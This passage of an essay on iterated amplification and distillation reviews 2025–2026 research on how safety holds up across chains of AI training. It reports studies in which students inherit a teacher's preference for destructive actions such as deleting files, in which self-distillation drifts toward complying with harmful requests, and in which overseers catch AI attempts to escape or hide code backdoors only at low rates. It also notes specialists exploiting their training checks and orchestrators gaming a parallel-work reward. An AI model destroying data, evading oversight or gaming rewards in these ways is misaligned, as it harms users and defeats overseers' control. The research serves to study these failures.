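Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for tasks that called for no deletion, such as listing a directory. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "wipe" or "purge", and trained a student of the same model type on the rest. On tasks such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student's first choice was a destructive action 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

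Results varied a lot between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of the increase was a general effect of training on plans in this format. To separate this from the effect of the teacher's trait, Dang and colleagues trained another student on plans from a teacher that had learned to prefer reversible actions. When the agents could investigate before acting, the general effect disappeared but the effect of the trait remained. In that test, 33.9% of the first student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

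The filter itself may have left a pattern in the plans it kept. The three main runs had 400 plans each, of which it kept only 64, 245 and 127, while it removed hardly any from the comparison teachers. Removing a particular kind of plan changes the overall mix, and an inspector who reads the plans one at a time can't see what is missing.

Nief and colleagues are sceptical about how general subliminal learning is. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small adjustment to them. The adjustment's *rank* limits how complex it can be. When they transferred a fondness for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with an original rate of 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and mostly disappeared when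 they removed the standard instructions before every training example.

A fragile effect can still be strong, as the share of answers that mentioned wolves reached 97.9% with different standard instructions. Dang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so it is unclear whether their result would hold with full training.

The trait usually passes on only when the teacher and student started as the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students did not pick up the trait from numbers generated by a teacher from another model family. For example, they named tigers in 2.6% of answers, compared with 8.4% before training. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between different small models, which was significant for six preferences taken together but not for every preference in every setting. The need for a shared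 starting point gives IDA little protection, because developers would normally build each new model from the same starting model as the last.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait without knowing in advance what the trait is. The experiment used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, so it might miss a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances.

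These experiments don't contradict the third premise, since every teacher already had the trait that its student picked up. But they show that the induction has less room for error, because if one group in the chain has a bad trait, training the next model on carefully cleaned answers may not remove it.

### Safe answers and an unsafe student

A more direct challenge comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They began with two models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The teacher was the same model as the student, except that it saw an extra phrase *f* after each request *x*. Training moved the student's answer without the phrase towards the teacher's answer with it:

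$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;\pi(y\mid x,f).$$

The updated student then became the next teacher. In one version, *f* was the single word "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. The phrase "I like Owls" also had a large effect. With "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

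Neither "Excellent" nor the remark about owls had made the original models more compliant, so a safety test of the first teacher would not have revealed a problem. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following also held up. Compliance also rose, though less strongly, when a simulated user praised the model for refusing, reaching as much as 64% in Qwen3.

The figures look worse than a typical run, partly because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the point in training at which harmful behaviour was highest. Harmless requests that the researchers had selected for the purpose caused the problem, but random ones did not. Each update used one request and one answer, so a "round" was far smaller than a round of IDA. The added phrase gave the teacher no new ability, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to amplification.

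Even so, the models began with safe answers and ended by complying with almost every harmful request. Roe and colleagues found that traits usually stayed the same or faded when models imitated their predecessors. One difference is that the teacher here was always slightly different from the student. Traits in their study did grow reliably when each round pushed the model in the same direction, and something similar may have happened here. A group of copies with a person in charge differs from a single copy by much more than one added word, and some of those differences could have the same effect.

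### How far one step can reach

The overseer has to notice if training goes wrong. Christiano expects this to be feasible because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last one that developers trusted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

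They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is *E<sub>G</sub>* and its opponent's is *E<sub>H</sub>*, the overseer wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Every step in a chain has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. The table gives the estimates for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

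| Game | The overseer's job | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. All four figures fall further when the final model is stronger.

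Shorter steps are not always better. Suppose both sides' skill at the game rises point for point with their general ability, and an overseer has an advantage of *A* points over an opponent who is equally able in general. A chain that covers a gap of *D* points in *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(n)=\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

For a gap of 400 points, this gives the following results.

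| Overseer's advantage between equals | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

An overseer with no advantage wins only half the time against an equally capable AI, and dividing the capability gap into smaller steps adds more chances to lose. An aligned AI with an IQ of 199 therefore cannot reliably supervise one with an IQ of 200 unless the task favours the supervisor. For a 90% chance that all 25 steps succeed, each step must succeed about 99.6% of the time, which requires the overseer to lead by roughly 950 Elo points at every step.

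IDA is meant to provide such a lead because its overseer is a group of copies with a person in charge, whereas Engels and colleagues used a single model as the overseer. They also instructed the opposing models to cheat. In IDA, the new model should not try to cheat if the induction has worked so far, so their figures are closer to the chance of catching a failure than to the chance that one occurs. They simulated only single steps and assumed that the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that in practice an error at one step could make later errors more or less likely.

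### A small loss over many rounds

Even a good procedure may fail occasionally. If each round independently has a probability δ of permanently losing good behaviour, that behaviour survives *n* rounds with probability (1 − δ)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Risk in each round | After 10 rounds | After 25 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 36.6% |
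| 5% | 59.9% | 27.7% | 0.6% |

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. If the risk of losing control is 1% per round, the half-life is about 69 rounds, and at 5% it is between 13 and 14. Fewer, larger rounds would help only if the risk per round grew more slowly than the size of the round.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that the risk in each round is independent. If the 1% represents doubt about whether the method works at all, the same doubt applies to every round, and good behaviour has a 99% chance of surviving all of them. In practice there would probably be both this shared risk and some independent risk in each round. A long run of successful rounds reduces the doubt about the method, but it is weaker evidence about rounds in which the models are much more capable than before.

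Good behaviour can also wear away gradually, like the models' accuracy. Let *d<sub>n</sub>* measure how far the model in round *n* has moved from the behaviour developers want. If each round adds a new departure δ and multiplies the old one by *c*, then

$$d_{n+1}=c\,d_n+\delta.$$

When *c* is 1, the total after 25 rounds is 25δ. When the group corrects half of the existing departure each time, *c* is 0.5 and the total never exceeds 2δ. When combining copies makes an existing departure 20% larger, *c* is 1.2 and the total after 25 rounds is about 472δ.

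Christiano's hopes for corrigibility amount to a claim that *c* is below 1, because a corrigible model would help people find and correct its faults. The person in charge also applies the same judgement in every round, which should pull the group back towards that judgement unless the copies have learned to influence her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw small changes accumulate, as they would if *c* were at least 1, but their setup had no group and no person in the loop.

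Developers could also try to reduce δ with a more cautious kind of imitation. The learner keeps several models of its demonstrator and asks the demonstrator what to do whenever the models disagree too much. Under suitable assumptions, this puts a limit on the chance that the learner does something the demonstrator would almost never do, and asking more often lowers the limit. The limits for successive rounds add up, so a longer chain needs a more cautious learner. From the second round on, the demonstrator is a group, which takes much longer to answer than one person does.

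## What each method costs, and whether amplified imitators can keep up

Even a method that preserved good behaviour perfectly would matter little if nobody could afford it, or if developers who ignored it built far more capable systems.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods, at sizes used earlier, with each other and with reinforcement learning. It lists the number of calls needed to answer one question after training. The counts are rough, because one call can produce a single word or thousands.

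| Method | Model calls per answer | Human labour | Training signal | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 11 copies | 11 | None | None | Mistakes that most copies make |
| Selection from 8 attempts, with 5 checks on each and one comparison of every pair | Up to 76 | Little, unless people write tests | None, or known answers if developers train the judge | Problems that no attempt solves, and wrong answers that the judge prefers |
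| Tree with 5 subquestions and 6 levels of delegation | 19,531 | Recording how people split questions | Those records | Bad splits, and wrong replies that the copy above accepts |
| Debate with two answers, four speeches and a verdict | 7, or 1 if users skip the debate | Verdicts on training debates | Who won | Flaws that the opponent misses or the judge doesn't recognise |
| IDA | 1 | Splitting questions and combining replies in every round | The group's answers | Mistakes that the group makes consistently, and faults on questions it rarely met |
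| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 1 | Writing tasks and checks | The result of each check | Anything the check doesn't measure |

The single call in the IDA row leaves out the calls needed to produce the training data. If a group needs *G* calls per answer and developers collect *N* answers from it, the data alone takes *NG* calls. The distilled model saves *G* − 1 calls per question, so distillation reduces the total only after users have asked more than *N* questions. A popular product would pass that point quickly, but a single research project might never reach it.

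### Errors that training never reaches

Christiano's main argument for debate in 2015 was about which subquestions a model gets trained on. He compared debate with a version of amplification that uses reinforcement learning. In that version, the model proposes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one after asking copies of the model some subquestions. The model learns to give the answer the person would pick. It learns to answer the subquestions in the same way, as if somebody had asked each one directly.

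Nobody can evaluate every reply in a large tree, so developers have to train on a sample. Suppose they follow one random branch down from each training question. If every question splits into five subquestions, and this happens at six levels, they reach any particular place at the bottom once in 15,625 attempts on average. If an error always sits in the same place at the bottom, there is a 53% chance that they will miss it in 10,000 training questions.

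A debater who knows about the error can reach it in six moves by disputing the branch that contains it at each level. The debater has an incentive to do this because exposing the error wins the debate. Training then concentrates on the places where answers go wrong.

This advantage depends on the debater knowing where the error is. In an obfuscated argument neither side knows, so the debater can do no better than pick branches at random. Debaters also have no reason to expose a mistake that both of their answers rely on. If the model makes the same kind of error throughout the tree, random sampling will soon find an example. Debate therefore helps most with rare errors that one of the debaters can already recognise.

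### Combining the methods

A tree could hold a debate over every reply before passing it up. At seven calls per debate, the tree in the table would need about 137,000 calls, but each copy would accept fewer wrong replies from below. If debate raised the share of wrong replies that copies catch and replace from 70% to 78%, about the gain Elasky and colleagues measured where debate helped, the error rate the tree can tolerate in each copy would rise from about 0.3% to about 1%.

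The tree would need fewer calls if two copies answered each subquestion and held a debate only when they disagreed. If they disagree on one subquestion in ten, the tree needs about 49,000 calls. This method would miss cases where both copies make the same error.

Debate can also filter a group's answers before developers train a new model on them. Suppose the group is right 80% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. About 7.7% of the approved answers are then wrong. If debate cuts the approval of wrong answers to 22%, that share falls to 5.8%. The new model would still learn only by imitation, but the errors left in its training data would be those the judge missed even after a debate, so later debates would probably have trouble finding them too.

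Hubinger describes a closer combination, in which one model *M* learns from three objectives at once:

$$L(M)=L_{\text{imitation}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{reward}}+\beta\,L_{\text{oversight}}.$$

The first term trains *M* to imitate the group Amp(M). The second rewards *M* when the person it advises does well at some task, such as the debate game. The third trains *M* away from behaviour that the group thinks could be catastrophic. α and β are the weights on the second and third terms.

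Developers can change the weights on imitation and reward during training. If the reward's weight, α, shrinks to zero, a perfectly trained model imitates HCH and keeps a skill it learned from the reward only if HCH could have produced it too. If the reward term dominates, the model does whatever earns the most reward, which is much harder to predict. Developers could also let the model pursue the reward as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. That approach is only as safe as a slightly altered HCH, and its safety also depends on how they measure the distance.

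### Hubinger's two tests

Hubinger's 2020 comparison of 11 proposals distinguished two requirements a safe method must meet to avoid falling behind. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it to train a system without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A method can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a system that imitates a mediocre chess player is easy to train but can't do those jobs.

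| Proposal | Training | Finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification, in which the model copies the group | Probably competitive for thinking in language, but not for fine motor control | Depends on whether people can always split hard tasks |
| Approval-based amplification, in which the model seeks the group's approval | May learn faster, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one | Might offer ideas that no person would have, or bad ideas that sound convincing |
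| Recursive reward modelling, in which the model pursues a reward learned from the group's feedback | Needs feedback but no demonstrations | Can learn long-term strategies, but the models in the tree may compete for control of it |
| Debate | Self-play worked in Go and in two video games, but a human judge limits the amount of data | Very strong in theory |

The last entry rests on a proof about debates with cross-examination, in which each debater can question earlier copies of the other. The proof shows that debaters with unlimited computing power could convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that contains all of EXP. Hubinger added that no real model has unlimited computing power, so the practical advantage might be very small.

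The methods that depart from imitation can find things people wouldn't think of. However, they lose the ideal of a tree made up entirely of people, an ideal that makes imitative amplification comparatively easy to analyse.

Hubinger left open whether powerful AI would need reinforcement learning. If it does, it doesn't matter that imitation takes few resources. He also thought a model might become a capable agent just by imitating one, such as a human.

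### Can an imitator keep learning?

A researcher who spends a year on an unfamiliar problem learns to think about it in ways she couldn't at the start. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that an imitation model can copy her as she was before or after that year, but can't copy the learning in between.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds of practice, adjusting its parameters as it goes. Developers train a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer's parameters. To continue as the program would, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing any of its own. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this,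 because it could discover the learning program itself. Training can only give a transformer whichever of its possible parameter settings comes closest.

Language models pick things up from the text in front of them, and Byrnes grants that this can imitate a few steps of learning. He thinks it stops there, and to show why, he imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks to a model whose training data contained nothing about the subject. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices, and most sentences in the books connect one unfamiliar idea with another. A person would study for weeks, and each chapter would change how she read the next, but the model has to make sense of all of it from scratch each time it writes a word.

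One reader replied that the model could work out what a matrix is, write notes explaining it in a way that suits itself, and start from those notes afterwards. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material, which the model again has to understand from scratch. The reader thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it can absorb quickly, though he considered current models bad at this. He also doubted that automating AI research would require inventions as deep as linear algebra. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment.

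Another reader pointed out that the limit comes from transformers, not from imitation. In one pass, a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most a number of learning steps proportional to *D*, regardless of its training, so a frozen model trained by reinforcement learning has the same limit. But reinforcement learning could discover new strategies during training, whereas imitation could only copy strategies that somebody already had.

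*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) reports an apparent counterexample. Researchers trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learners improving over many episodes. Given a new task, the transformer also improved across episodes with its parameters fixed, and it needed less data than the learners it had copied. Byrnes is sceptical of this result and of later ones like it. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may then win in two, but has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. He suggests ending the records before the teacher reaches its best play and checking whether the imitator surpasses everything it saw.

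The computation required is a further obstacle. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) points out that a learning record can run to millions of steps, and that a transformer's computation grows with the square of the record's length. A record ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times the computation.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary language models more directly in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* They showed six models five earlier attempts at a programming problem, each with its score. A model that learned from consequences should do better with true scores than with false ones. In 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did better after seeing the attempts with true scores than when it started afresh. But true scores beat both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those 147.

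The models mostly repeated what they had seen. When Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts without scores, the share of its new programs that matched one of the ten rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. Showing the attempts increased copying of the worst one more than copying of the best one. This fits Byrnes's view that a frozen model imitates its context and learns little from results. However, the largest models tested were mid-range ones such as GPT-5-mini. The researchers also showed the models only raw attempts and scores, without the written reflections that the reader had in mind.

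The usual reply to Byrnes is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. A defender of this view imagined a model that keeps updating its parameters as it works, using a learning method it acquired by imitating how people learn. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle, if developers could write down a family of learning programs that included the human one and then search it for the best match. He proposed a test in which developers would train a model on records of AlphaZero improving at chess from beginner to grandmaster strength, a rating of about 2500, and then see whether the model could reach 3500 by itself. Both agreed that current methods would fail. The defender expected future imitators to succeed if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

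If the parameters change for any other reason, the system is no longer a pure imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then learns from the score, it will soon stop being kind to them. The arguments that imitating people is safe don't apply to the resulting player.

IDA avoids part of the objection because each round of distillation changes the parameters, so the series of models can learn even though no single model does. Between rounds, though, the group has only its notes, and it must produce something new for the next model to learn. Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models can invent useful concepts and train them into itself. When a reader cited a recent success in mathematics, he replied that the system had used a proof checker to identify valid proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries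 without one.

### What developers built in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is now the standard way to turn a base model into a strong reasoner in one field, according to *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026). This produces separate specialists, such as one for competition mathematics and another for programming, which developers then have to combine.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its own models, describes doing this in two stages. DeepSeek first trained a separate expert for each area, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each expert imitated good examples and then learned by reinforcement. DeepSeek then distilled all the experts into one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process that combined twelve specialists, including ones for coding and office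 work, into a single released model.

Both used *on-policy* distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher assesses them. For a student π<sub>S</sub> and a teacher π<sub>T</sub>, training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[\log \pi_S(y\mid x)-\log \pi_T(y\mid x)\big],$$

which is large when the student writes things that the teacher would hardly ever write. Suppose a teacher uses two methods equally often and the student can manage only one. Ordinary imitation penalises the student without limit for never using the other, but here the penalty is only log 2, or about 0.69.

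This addresses a weakness that Christiano saw in plain imitation. A student that can't copy its teacher exactly may copy it in a useless way, like a robot that reproduces most of the movement of picking up a glass but misses the glass. On-policy training also covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, which a fixed set of the teacher's answers might never include. But for every teacher, developers have to generate fresh answers from the student, have them assessed and run training steps.

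Some developers also run many agents in parallel. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans a task, creates subagents as needed and combines their reports. The subagents work at the same time and can have different roles, tools and models. This resembles the top of a tree of agents, but in HCH every member can delegate and is a copy of the same person.

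The best documented example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its orchestrator can create up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 allows 300. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement, with the reward

$$r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

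The first term rewards the quality of the result, and the others reward working in parallel and finishing subtasks. Their weights change over the course of training. An orchestrator could earn the parallel reward by creating subagents that do nothing useful, so Moonshot also used a measure that distinguishes real parallel progress from useless activity. According to the survey, Moonshot hasn't published the full method, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

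These systems use delegation, parallel copies and distillation, which are all part of the amplification idea, but their improvement has a different source than in IDA. IDA improves on a model by combining copies of it, whereas DeepSeek's teachers were better because each had been trained with rewards in its own field. Distilling them into one model gives it the breadth of all the specialists, but no reason to expect it to beat the best of them in any one field.

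The safety argument doesn't apply either. Christiano's induction has to start from a well-behaved model, but a specialist trained by reinforcement may have learned to exploit the checks used in its training, and a student that imitates it may learn to do the same. When an orchestrator is trained on results, no person chooses how it splits a task, and the training reinforces whatever way of splitting scores well, even if it is harmful.

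Developers' choices suggest that amplified imitators are not currently competitive, but this evidence is indirect. None of these reports compares its system with a group of pure imitators built from the same base model and given the same amount of compute. Developers also had a particular reason to prefer reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning has less of an advantage on tasks such as judging a research plan, which nobody can check automatically.

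Another of Hubinger's proposals would not require imitators to keep up. Developers would train an agent by reinforcement to do the work, while an amplified imitator helped a person oversee it. The imitator would learn to give the person the information needed to predict the agent's actions and match its performance. The agent's training would penalise behaviour that the person, with this help, judged likely to be catastrophic. The imitator would only have to explain strategies, which is probably easier than inventing them, but it would fail if the agent's strategies became too complicated for a person to follow.
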